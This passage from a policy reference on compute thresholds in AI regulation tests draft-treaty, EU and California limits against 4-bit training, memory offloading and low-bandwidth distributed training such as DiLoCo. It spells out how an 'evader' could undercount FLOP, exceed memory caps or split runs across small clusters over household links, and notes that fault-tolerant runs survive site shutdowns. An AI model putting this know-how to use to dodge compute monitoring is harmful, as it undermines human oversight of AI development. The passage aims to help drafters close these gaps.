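- Nemotron 3 Super kept a median of 99.8% of its 16-bit accuracy after quantization to 4 bits.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) puts the median for its 4-bit versions at 99.4% to 99.5% over 35 benchmarks.
- For Nemotron 3 Nano Omni the median drop was under 1% on 25 benchmarks of text, images, video and audio.
- In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models of many sizes, NVFP4 cost the 375-billion-parameter model 0.6 points on average over three short tests, and the 32-billion-parameter model 1.1 points.

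Quantization lowers the scores of small models more. In *K2-Horizon*, a different 4-bit format lowered the score of the model with 3.7 billion parameters by 6.9 points and that of the model with 0.9 billion by 5.3. This matters little to an overseer, because small models fit below any threshold even at 16 bits. The tests used short texts, so they don't measure how well the quantized models handle very long ones.

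To keep trillion-parameter models off unmonitored clusters, a drafter would have to lower the memory limit to around 600 gigabytes. One standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so this limit would burden ordinary research as much as a cluster threshold below eight chips.

### Which counting rule low precision can exploit

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token whether each operation uses 16 bits or 4. A rule that counts every operation equally therefore gives the same total at any precision, and the developer only finishes sooner. A rule that gives less weight to shorter numbers produces a smaller total for the same model. Nemotron 3 Super shows the difference:

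| Rule | Weight of a 4-bit operation | Count for Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Full | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| California's SB 53 | Full, on a plain reading | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Draft treaty: 16-bit equivalent or actual number, whichever is higher | Full | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit equivalent only (hypothetical) | One quarter | About 6.5 × 10^23 |

The last row assumes that 15% of the operations ran in 16 bits. Under that rule, the treaty's 10^24 threshold would no longer prohibit the run. The treaty prevents this by using the higher figure. Its 16-bit equivalent matters only for formats longer than 16 bits, which developers rarely use for the bulk of training.

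California's statute counts "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in the old American order, and doesn't specify a bit length. The phrase most naturally means that each operation counts once, but a developer close to 10^26 could argue for weighting operations by bit length. A short definition would remove the ambiguity.

The EU's rule is the clearest. The guidelines that the Commission's AI Office (2025) applies require providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". However, one of the two counting methods they offer could still lead to an undercount. It multiplies the number of chips by the time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, but the guidelines don't specify the format in which to take the peak speed. One worked example uses the H100's 16-bit speed, 989 trillion operations per second, without giving the precision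 of the training run. A provider that trained on B200s with the 4-bit recipe and entered the 16-bit speed would report only about 36% of the true count. A run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would appear just below the EU's 10^25 threshold. The error would far exceed the 30% margin that the guidelines allow, so the provider would be breaking the rule, though it could do so by honest mistake. Requiring providers to use the peak speed of the format they trained in, or to check the result against a count from model size and tokens, would remove the problem.

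Counting every operation equally protects a training-run threshold, and a cluster threshold needs the same rule. The draft treaty counts operations for training runs but TPP for clusters, so seven B200s can reach the prohibition threshold in half the time that Scher and colleagues calculated. Sixteen H100s have a peak speed of about 31,700 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the cluster threshold were set at that speed, measured in whichever format a chip runs fastest, only three B200s would fit under it, and they would need at least 2.3 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The drawback is that the threshold would also cover owners of four B200s who never train in 4 bits.

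## Step three: test the threshold against memory offloading

In step two, 4-bit arithmetic barely changed the size of model an unmonitored cluster can train, because the optimiser's data stay at 32 bits. Memory offloading moves those data out of accelerator memory and into the computer's main memory (host memory) or onto a disk. It is therefore the main test for any threshold set in gigabytes, such as the draft treaty's 1,280-gigabyte limit. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) points out that the treaty puts "no restriction on CPU RAM", meaning host memory.

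Rahman estimates that a 1,280-gigabyte limit cuts the largest model an unregistered cluster can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Under this limit, an evader needs about five times as many clusters to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run costs roughly 50% more. These figures apply when the whole training state sits in accelerator memory. Offloading lets part of it sit elsewhere but slows training, and a drafter needs to know by how much.

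### What fills accelerator memory

*SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists what a standard training run keeps in memory. The last column shows what offloading does with each part.

| Data | Bytes per parameter | When training uses it | What offloading does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameters, 16-bit | 2 | Throughout the step | Leaves it in place, or loads one layer at a time |
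| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | Second half of the step | Sends it to host memory as each layer finishes |
| Master copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | Once, at the end | Keeps it in host memory |
| Optimiser's running averages, 32-bit | 8 | Once, at the end | Keeps them in host memory or on disk |
| Activations | Depends on the amount of text | Twice | Leaves them, moves them or recomputes them |

Activations are the intermediate results of the model's prediction, which the accelerator needs again to compute the gradient. The other rows add up to 16 bytes, slightly more than the 14 in step one. Twelve of the 16 hold data used once per training step, so they are the obvious ones to move.

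A model in use needs memory for its parameters and for the cached context, which stores intermediate results from the text so far to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the many "experts" in a layer, so most of the parameters are idle at any moment.

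### One training step with the optimiser in host memory

ZeRO-Offload, which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, set the pattern. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperOffload*, describe how it works:

1. The accelerator holds the 16-bit parameters and computes the gradient, starting from the model's last layer. As it finishes each group of layers, it sends that part of the gradient to host memory.
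2. The computer's ordinary processor waits for the whole gradient, measures its overall size and shrinks it if it is too large. Developers do this to keep training stable.
3. The processor updates the running averages and the master copy, which never leave host memory.
4. It sends the new parameters back in 16 bits, and the accelerator starts the next step.

Only four bytes per parameter cross the link in each step, two in each direction. The update takes little arithmetic, so a slow processor can do it, and the running averages never have to cross the link. The method cuts the accelerator memory the model needs by a factor of about eight.

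The drawback of offloading is that the accelerator spends time waiting. When Lian and colleagues ran ZeRO-Offload on NVIDIA's GH200, which packages an H100-class accelerator with a processor, the accelerator was idle for 40% to 50% of each step. To reduce the wait, their method, SuperOffload, starts the update before the whole gradient has arrived and undoes it in the rare cases where the size check fails.

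Other systems also move the parameters off the accelerator. ZeRO-Infinity (2021) could keep them in host memory or on disk. FlexGen (2023) did the same for running models, and generated about one token per second from a 175-billion-parameter model on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps everything in host memory and uses the accelerator as a temporary workspace. While the accelerator computes one layer, the next layer's parameters load into a second buffer. The accelerator discards each layer after use and fetches it again to compute its gradient. Without the second buffer, speed fell by 31%.

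### Why a slow link can be good enough

The link to host memory is far slower than accelerator memory. An H200, the successor to the H100, reads its own memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A current PCIe link, the standard connection inside a server, carries 64 GB/s in each direction, which is 75 times slower. The GH200's link carries 450 GB/s in each direction, about a ninth of the speed of its accelerator memory. Fast disks transfer only 5 to 14 GB/s.

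Training can tolerate this because the accelerator uses each parameter many times after loading it. Lian and colleagues compare the two times for the model's prediction, which takes two operations per parameter for every token. Loading a parameter takes two bytes, however many tokens follow. The times are therefore equal when

tokens per pass = chip speed / link speed

With an H100 running at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a link of 64 gigabytes per second, software can load data during the computation without slowing it down if the chip processes more than about 15,500 tokens at a time. On the GH200, the threshold is only 2,200 tokens.

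Modern methods stay far above both. Yuan and colleagues put 163,000 tokens through one GH200 in each step, and Yang and colleagues put 262,000 through each of four H100s. Batches that large fit because the parameters no longer occupy the accelerator's memory. By the same formula, running a model is harder to offload than training one, because a model writing an answer processes one new token per request at a time, so the accelerator reuses each parameter much less.

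### How much speed offloading costs

The most useful measurements for a drafter come from Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026), in *TRANSIT*, who tested several methods on H100 clusters, including some with exactly 16 chips. The table lists their results alongside those of other groups, with speeds in trillions of FLOP per second.

| Method | Model | Accelerators and their total memory | Speed per chip and cost of offloading |
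|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Offload | Llama 3, 70 billion | 16 H100s, 1,280 GB | 272; 35% below 24 chips without offloading |
| ZeRO-Infinity | Llama 3, 70 billion | 16 H100s, 1,280 GB | 305; 27% below 24 chips |
| TRANSIT | Llama 3, 70 billion | 16 H100s, 1,280 GB | 433; 4% above 24 chips |
| TRANSIT | Llama 4 Scout, 109 billion | 16 H100s, 1,280 GB | 25% below 64 chips without offloading |
| SuperOffload | Up to 25 billion | 1 GH200, 96 GB | Up to 67% faster than no offloading, on models that fit either way |
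| MegaTrain | 32 billion | 1 GH200, 96 GB | Over 250; about 12% below its speed on a 7-billion model |
| SlideDP | 72 billion | 4 H100s, 320 GB | 450 to 500; about 8% to 15% below computing alone |
| SlideDP | 72 billion | 4 RTX 4090s, 96 GB | 60; about half its speed on models up to 32 billion |

Offloading sometimes makes training faster. In the Llama 3 test, 16 chips exchanged less data than 24 did, which saved more time than accessing host memory added. SuperOffload gains speed because the processor does the update while the accelerator keeps computing, and because the freed memory can hold activations that the accelerator would otherwise have to recompute.

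The Llama 4 Scout result matters most for the draft treaty. Training that model in Kim and colleagues' setup takes about 4.3 terabytes of memory, more than three times the treaty's limit. Yet 16 H100s, which are exactly at the limit, trained it with offloading at 75% of the per-chip speed of the 64-chip cluster. This comparison somewhat understates the slowdown from offloading, because the larger cluster also loses time to communication between its chips. A fairer baseline for an evader would be 16 chips training a smaller model that fits in their memory, and the slowdown relative to that could be larger.

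Results also depend heavily on the software. Kim and colleagues let NVIDIA's driver place the data for the first half of a step, then have the accelerator read whatever has ended up in host memory without copying it over first. When they switched a tenth of the way through the step instead, speed on a 70-billion-parameter model fell from over 250 trillion FLOP per second to 4.8 trillion, because data that the accelerator needed constantly were still in host memory.

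Offloading doesn't degrade the model the way low precision can, since the machine does the same arithmetic in a different place. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and it got 92.5% of the answers right, compared with 92.4% using ZeRO-Offload's successor. But these tests are short and mostly cover fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues typically measured speed over 15 steps, which is little evidence of whether a machine would keep working through a two-year run.

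Host memory becomes the next constraint. Yuan and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model of 120 billion parameters on a single H200 with 141 gigabytes of accelerator memory, but the server needed 1.5 terabytes of host memory. The model's training state takes up 1.44 terabytes of that, at 12 bytes per parameter. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of large-scale reinforcement learning, describes the same constraint. Its eight accelerators keep about 1.4 tebibytes of offloaded data on a server with 2 terabytes of memory, and the team stops training when free memory runs low.

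Offloading to disk would relieve that pressure, but with a much larger loss of speed. When Yuan and colleagues ran Ratel, an earlier system that offloads to disk, on a GH200, it reached 11 trillion FLOP per second on a 32-billion-parameter model, against more than 250 trillion for their own method. They attribute the gap to the disks. Although they were testing a competing system, a gap of more than twentyfold fits the difference in link speeds.

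### Running a model with its experts in host memory

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution*, ran DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) on a server with one H100 and 1,152 gigabytes of host memory. They stored the parameters in host memory in a 4-bit format. At 16 bits, the parameters would take 1.34 and 2 terabytes, which is more than the host memory could hold, so the result depends on combining offloading with low precision.

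In each layer, the accelerator does the work that every token needs and keeps the cached context. A small component called the gate then picks eight of DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts for each token, and the software counts how many tokens each expert has received. Each expert takes up about 27 megabytes. On an older card that Xu and colleagues also tested, copying one across the link took 1.1 milliseconds, whether it served one token or fifty. The software therefore copies the busiest experts to the accelerator and leaves the rest to the processor, which reads them straight from host memory. The processor and accelerator work at the same time, and the accelerator adds up the results.

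The division works because some experts receive much more work than others. With 360 requests at once, the busiest 30% of experts received about 70% of the work. KTransformers, a widely used system from 2025, runs all of these experts on the processor, and in one test its speed levelled off at 40 to 44 tokens per second regardless of how many requests arrived together. Xu and colleagues' method was 1.45 to 4.4 times as fast as the best alternative on the H100 with DeepSeek-R1. On Kimi K2, it produced 44 to 300 tokens per second in total with 30 to 600 requests running together.

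DeepSeek-R1 produced 47 tokens per second across 30 requests, or about 1.6 per request. Each user would find this slow, since most people read faster. At two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters used per token, the total output takes less than 1% of the arithmetic an H100 can do. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes a similar system that also measures, while running, how long each option takes, so methods are still improving.

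This overturns a conclusion from step two, where keeping trillion-parameter models off unmonitored clusters seemed to require a memory limit of around 600 gigabytes. One H100 has 80 gigabytes, and no limit on accelerator memory that exempts ordinary research machines can stop a small group from running such a model slowly. Serving thousands of users still takes many accelerators, which a limit on total computing speed would cover.

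### What this does to each kind of threshold

Offloading barely affects training-run thresholds because it moves data without changing the number of operations. The exception is recomputation, in which a developer discards activations to save memory and recalculates them later. This repeats up to two of the six operations per parameter per token. A count of the operations the hardware performed would include the repeats, but a count based on model size and tokens would miss them. Developers also recompute without offloading, so a drafter should specify whether repeated operations count, regardless of offloading.

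Cluster thresholds set in FLOP/s or TPP don't change either, because the accelerators are as fast as before and the ordinary processors add very little. The GH200's ordinary processor performs about 3 trillion operations per second, compared with 990 trillion for its accelerator. Chip thresholds based on TPP are unaffected for the same reason, but they don't measure the speed of the link to host memory, which largely determines how well a chip can offload.

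The operation count gives the least protection against fine-tuning. At 14 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte, so accelerator memory once kept full fine-tuning of such models off small machines. Yang and colleagues did it on four gaming cards with a combined 96 gigabytes of memory. At their measured speed, training on a billion tokens would take about three weeks and 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is one twenty-third of the amount at which the draft treaty starts monitoring.

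Memory offloading makes thresholds set in accelerator memory much less effective. The following figures are this reference's own estimates. At 14 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes hold about 91 billion parameters. If only the working copy and the gradient stay on the accelerators, each parameter takes 4 bytes, and the same memory holds about 320 billion. Activations also need space, which would lower that number somewhat, but moving the gradient to host memory as well would raise it again. The 12 bytes per parameter kept in host memory total 3.8 terabytes, which just fits in two standard eight-chip servers with 2 terabytes of host memory each.

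Offloading lets an evader train a larger model, but that doesn't always help. As step one showed, sixteen H100s working alone are already well matched to a 91-billion-parameter model. By the Chinchilla rule, a 320-billion-parameter model would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which would take those chips 24 years. The owner of a single H100 cluster therefore gains almost nothing from offloading. Clusters with little memory for their speed, such as the 17 TPU v6e chips from step one, gain more because offloading would let them train a model large enough to match their speed.

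The main beneficiaries are several clusters that share one run, because together they can supply the operations that a larger model needs. Take a run of 10^25 FLOP:

- On a 91-billion-parameter model, the run overtrains about tenfold. By Rahman's figures, the result is as good as a balanced run with 54% of the operations.
- On a 320-billion-parameter model, the run is close to balanced and loses almost nothing.

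Offloading is therefore worthwhile only if it slows the clusters by less than about 46%. The break-even point depends on the size of the run. For a run just above the treaty's 10^24 limit, a slowdown of about 2% cancels the gain.

The measured slowdowns of 8% to 25% for recent methods are well inside the margin at 10^25 FLOP, and even the 27% to 35% of the 2021 methods would leave offloading worthwhile. But nobody has published a test with 320 billion parameters on 16 chips, and the processors might not keep up. In each step they have to read and rewrite 12 bytes per parameter, which moves 7.7 terabytes in all. Yang and colleagues estimate that the processor in their H100 server handles this work at about 183 gigabytes per second, so two such servers would need 21 seconds per step.

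Whether 21 seconds matters depends on the batch size. With a million tokens per step, the 16 accelerators would compute for about two minutes at the speed assumed in step one, and the update could run alongside that computation or add at most 17% to the time. With 100,000 tokens, they would compute for only 12 seconds and then wait for the processors to finish the update. The cluster would run at 58% of its full speed at best, barely above break-even. Clusters sharing a run would also have to send each other updates, and a model of 320 billion parameters produces 3.5 times as much data to send as one of 91 billion.

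A drafter should therefore treat 1,280 gigabytes as a limit on how quickly and conveniently a small cluster can train a large model, and should not rely on it to cap the model's size. Rahman's fivefold increase in the number of clusters is an upper estimate of the limit's effect on an evader who offloads. Counting host memory too would close the gap in principle, but ordinary database servers also have terabytes of it, so the definition would need to cover only machines with accelerators.

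## Step four: test the threshold against training over slow links

In step three, offloading helped most when several small clusters shared one run. Clusters that share a run have to keep their copies of the model in sync. The link-speed clauses in cluster definitions are based on the assumption that this takes connections of 25 to 300 gigabits per second. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to keep the copies in sync with several thousand times less communication, with some loss of quality.

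*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation runs a single job across several of its own clusters, from decentralised training, in which independent contributors lend hardware to a common run. Policy discussions often confuse the two.

Large companies already use distributed training. Google trained Gemini 1 and 1.5 across multiple data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, is feasible. Governments also have lawful reasons to want distributed training. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* puts Europe's operating capacity in early 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, against 1.4 million in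 the United States, and notes that distributed training adds no chips but could let Europe combine the ones it has. Smaller companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI carry out decentralised runs, which pool other people's machines over the internet.

### Why ordinary data parallelism fails over the internet

In ordinary data parallelism, the replicas exchange a full gradient after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long that would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, at a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per parameter, sending a gradient and receiving the average moves 43 trillion bits, which takes about eight days. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would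 take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for the network.

On the same connection, a model could have at most 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes. Training a larger model requires communicating less often, sending fewer bits, or keeping the chips working during the transfer.

### How DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", makes the exchanges rarer. One round has five steps:

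1. Every replica starts from the same parameters.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps, with an ordinary optimiser (the inner optimiser). Published runs have used values of H from about 24 to 500.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is as long as the model itself and sums up everything the replica learned in the round.
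4. The replicas exchange their differences and average them.
5. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the starting parameters. Every replica loads the result and begins the next round.

With M replicas, this is

Δ_m = θ_start − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

where θ stands for the parameters. Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.000 and two replicas move it to 0.990 and 0.994. The differences are 0.010 and 0.006, their average is 0.008, and a plain average would set the parameter to 0.992. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which means that it carries on partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This gives much better models than plain averaging.

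The replicas now send one list of numbers every H steps instead of every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight replicas performed as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

The weakness is that replicas drift apart while they train alone. Rahman compares them to two walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. The problem gets worse as the number of replicas grows.

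### Sending the update in pieces, without waiting

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because a replica sends nothing for H steps and then has to send everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different points in the round. The replica keeps training while a fragment travels and merges the result a few steps later. With 4-bit updates as well, Epoch AI estimates a saving of about 100 times compared with ordinary data parallelism.

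The fragments are essential. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of the overlap without them, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's whole update was sent at once. Training collapsed after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The overlap also saved almost no time on slow links, because the recommended maximum overlap is five steps and a long transfer takes longer than that.

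A run of this kind still moves at the pace of its slowest replica, and one failure can stop it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's next version, which removes that dependence. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors. It collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, merges them with more weight on learners that have processed more text, and sends back the result. If a learner fails, the others carry on, and it catches up when it returns.

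Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight learners. It averaged 69.8 on a group of text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary data parallelism. They then simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average. The eight learners spent 88% of the allotted time on useful work, against 58% for data parallelism. The method also worked with two different types of Google chip in one run, but only when the syncer waited briefly for slower learners. Without that pause, the average score on image tests fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

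These experiments trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and ran inside Google's network. For an overseer, the important result is that training tolerated failures, so closing one site would slow such a run without ending it. Kryś and colleagues list this loss of "shutdownability" among the main governance risks of both distributed and decentralised training.

### Compressing the update

Developers can also shrink each update. Rounding its numbers from 32 bits to 8 or 4 bits makes it four or eight times smaller. To shrink it much further, a replica has to leave out most of the numbers, which is called sparsification.

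SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), does both. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the settings they used to train a model of 72 billion parameters:

1. The replica takes its difference for the round and adds 95% of the remainder that it left unsent in earlier rounds.
2. It divides the sum into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 largest in each block.
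3. It rounds each of those to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position in the block.
4. It stores everything that it dropped or rounded away as the new remainder.

Each block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits uncompressed, a reduction of 146 times. Most of those 896 bits encode positions. Lidin and colleagues calculate that a perfect code would need 7.36 bits per position, which would raise the compression to about 219 times, but they found that such a code took too long to compute.

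Storing the remainder is called error feedback. It lets small changes add up across rounds until the replica sends them. Without it, a parameter that should move by a tiny amount in every round would never be among the 64 largest, so it would never change.

Error feedback is not enough by itself. In the SparseLoCo experiments, adding sparsification to standard DiLoCo made the model substantially worse at high compression, with or without error feedback. SparseLoCo uses a simpler outer step than DiLoCo, a plain subtraction without momentum. It achieved a lower loss than DiLoCo at every communication interval tested between 15 and 100 steps while sending much less data.

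### Two clusters and one household connection

The largest model that fits into the memory of 16 H100s has 91 billion parameters. One uncompressed 32-bit update is 364 gigabytes, which takes 8.1 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Compressing the update by a factor of 146 reduces it to 2.5 gigabytes, which takes 199 seconds to send.

Whether 199 seconds is long depends on how much computing happens between updates. Suppose each cluster processes about 393,000 tokens per step, as each contributor to Covenant-72B did. At the speed from step one (50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic), a step takes 13.6 seconds and 30 steps take 6.8 minutes. The table gives the share of time that two such clusters would spend computing if they paused computation during every transfer. It assumes that each cluster sends and receives at the same time.

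| Link speed | Where the figure comes from | Ordinary data parallelism | DiLoCo, 30 steps | DiLoCo, 30 steps, compressed 146 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Gbit/s | Commerce Department proposal (2024) | 58% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 100 Gbit/s | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 32% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 25 Gbit/s | Draft treaty (2025) | 10% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 0.1 Gbit/s | Household broadband | 0.05% | 1.4% | 67% |

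The treaty's limit of 25 gigabits per second would have been reasonable against ordinary data parallelism, which leaves the chips idle 90% of the time at that speed. With DiLoCo alone, the chips compute 78% of the time, and adding compression makes the link's speed almost irrelevant.

Sending the update in pieces could recover most of the remaining loss on the household line. If the clusters divide it into 30 fragments and send one per step, each fragment takes 6.6 seconds, about half the length of a step, so the chips never have to wait. But Epoch AI warns that developers have not yet tested many of these techniques together or at scale.

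Bandwidth needs grow with the number of clusters. If each of 20 clusters downloads every other cluster's update, it receives 19 updates per round, which takes over an hour at 100 megabits per second. A central server can average the updates before the clusters download them, but each cluster sends a different selection of numbers, so the average is harder to compress than any single update.

### How much quality is lost

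*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful measurements. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, which synchronised every 30 steps. Every method got separately tuned settings and the same number of tokens, about 20 per parameter for nearly all sizes. The researchers then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the difference in loss from data parallelism, where a positive number means a worse model.

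| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and mostly shrinks as the model grows. Two replicas matched or slightly beat data parallelism from 2.4 billion parameters upwards. Using a single replica saves no communication, but the outer optimiser still improves training a little. The single-replica result is therefore the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of splitting a run, and against it the penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters is 1.5%. The trend with size is less certain for the largest models, because the gap for four replicas was no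 smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

Synchronising less often also raised the loss, though less for larger models. In Rahman's model of distributed training, this effect amounts to 2% to 10% of the operations for the runs he considers.

Epoch AI interprets the results as a 1.5-fold loss of compute when a run goes from one replica to eight. The conversion rule from step two gives a factor of 2.2 for the smallest model and 1.3 for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their model sizes implies about 1.6.

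For larger groups, Epoch AI assumes another factor of 1.5 for each further eightfold increase in replicas. A run with 64 replicas would need 2.25 times the operations of a centralised one, and a run with 10,000 about six times. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate. Rahman estimates larger losses. He calculates a factor of 2.7 for 34 replicas of a 160-billion-parameter model, where Epoch AI's rule gives 2.0. He assumes a loss of about a fifth even for two replicas of the 91-billion-parameter model, although Charles and colleagues found none at 10 billion parameters.

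The experiments behind Rahman's factors used at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, and he extrapolates from them to as many as 250 times as many replicas. No controlled experiment has tested either extrapolation at the scale of the draft treaty's limits. The penalty for using a few clusters is small on all of these estimates. For hundreds of clusters, a factor of three to seven is a reasonable planning range.

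### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Two decentralised training runs show what the methods achieve outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Prime Intellect and 30 hardware contributors trained across three continents in 42 days. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, and in May Rahman called it the largest published DiLoCo-type run.

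| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Operations | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Hardware per site | 8 H100s | 8 B200s, sometimes more |
| Most sites at once | 14 | 20 |
| Steps between updates | 100 | 30 |
| Compression of each update | 4 times | Over 146 times |
| Computing per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
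| Synchronising per round | 7.8 minutes worldwide, 1.7 within the USA | 70 seconds |
| Share of time computing | 83% worldwide, 96% within the USA | 94.5% |

Both runs exceeded the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty starts monitoring, and Covenant-72B reached about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty prohibits training. An INTELLECT-1 site had half the hardware that the treaty allows without monitoring. A Covenant site with eight B200s had one chip too many to stay below the treaty's limit on computing speed.

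Covenant-72B was also open to anyone with suitable hardware. Software scored each contributor's update by how much it improved the model on a sample of text, and used the 20 best updates in each round. At least 70 contributors took part over the run. INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors, and its network was more fragile. When 4 of 12 sites dropped out together, training became less stable and the team went back to a saved version of the model.

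Lidin and colleagues tested both models and several others under the same conditions. MMLU tests broad knowledge, ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | How trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | Internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
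| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | One cluster | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience, 40 billion | Internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion | One cluster | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | One cluster | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as two centralised models of similar size that were trained on more tokens. That is strong evidence that the method works at this scale, but weak evidence about how much quality is lost, because Covenant-72B used newer, better-filtered web text than LLaMA-2, which dates from 2023. Patel and Han's experiments in step one showed how much better data alone can improve a model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Training over the internet also does not always work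 well. Consilience, from Nous Research, used a different method that communicates at every step, and it scored below INTELLECT-1 despite having four times as many parameters.

The communication figures for Covenant-72B also need care. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. A compressed update of this model is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading it would take 145 seconds and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds would fit if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger, or if much of the transfer happened while the chips were computing. It is safer to assume that the run used links of up to about 4 gigabits per second, which was also the top speed between INTELLECT-1's sites. That is still less than a sixth of the treaty's figure.

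The share of time spent computing also differs from the utilisation in step one. Covenant-72B's batch size implies that each B200 ran at only about a quarter of its 16-bit peak during the 20 minutes allotted for computing. INTELLECT-1's chips reached 36% to 41% of their peak, compared with 43% without communication. Scher and colleagues' assumption of half the peak is therefore high for a small cluster that shares a run.

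Slow links matter even less for further training of an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the scores. Epoch AI explains that the machines writing the answers can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they can fetch new parameters while they work. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model further with help from more than 800 machines. This is relevant to the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, which a single cluster of 16 H100s can already exceed in 73 days.

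### How fast these runs are growing

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralised ones. Compute for decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. But the 20-fold rate includes very small early projects. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew eightfold in 16 months, or slightly under fivefold a year, which would not close the gap.

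Epoch AI expects bandwidth to remain manageable and sees hardware supply as the real constraint. It thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, forecasting that overseers could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

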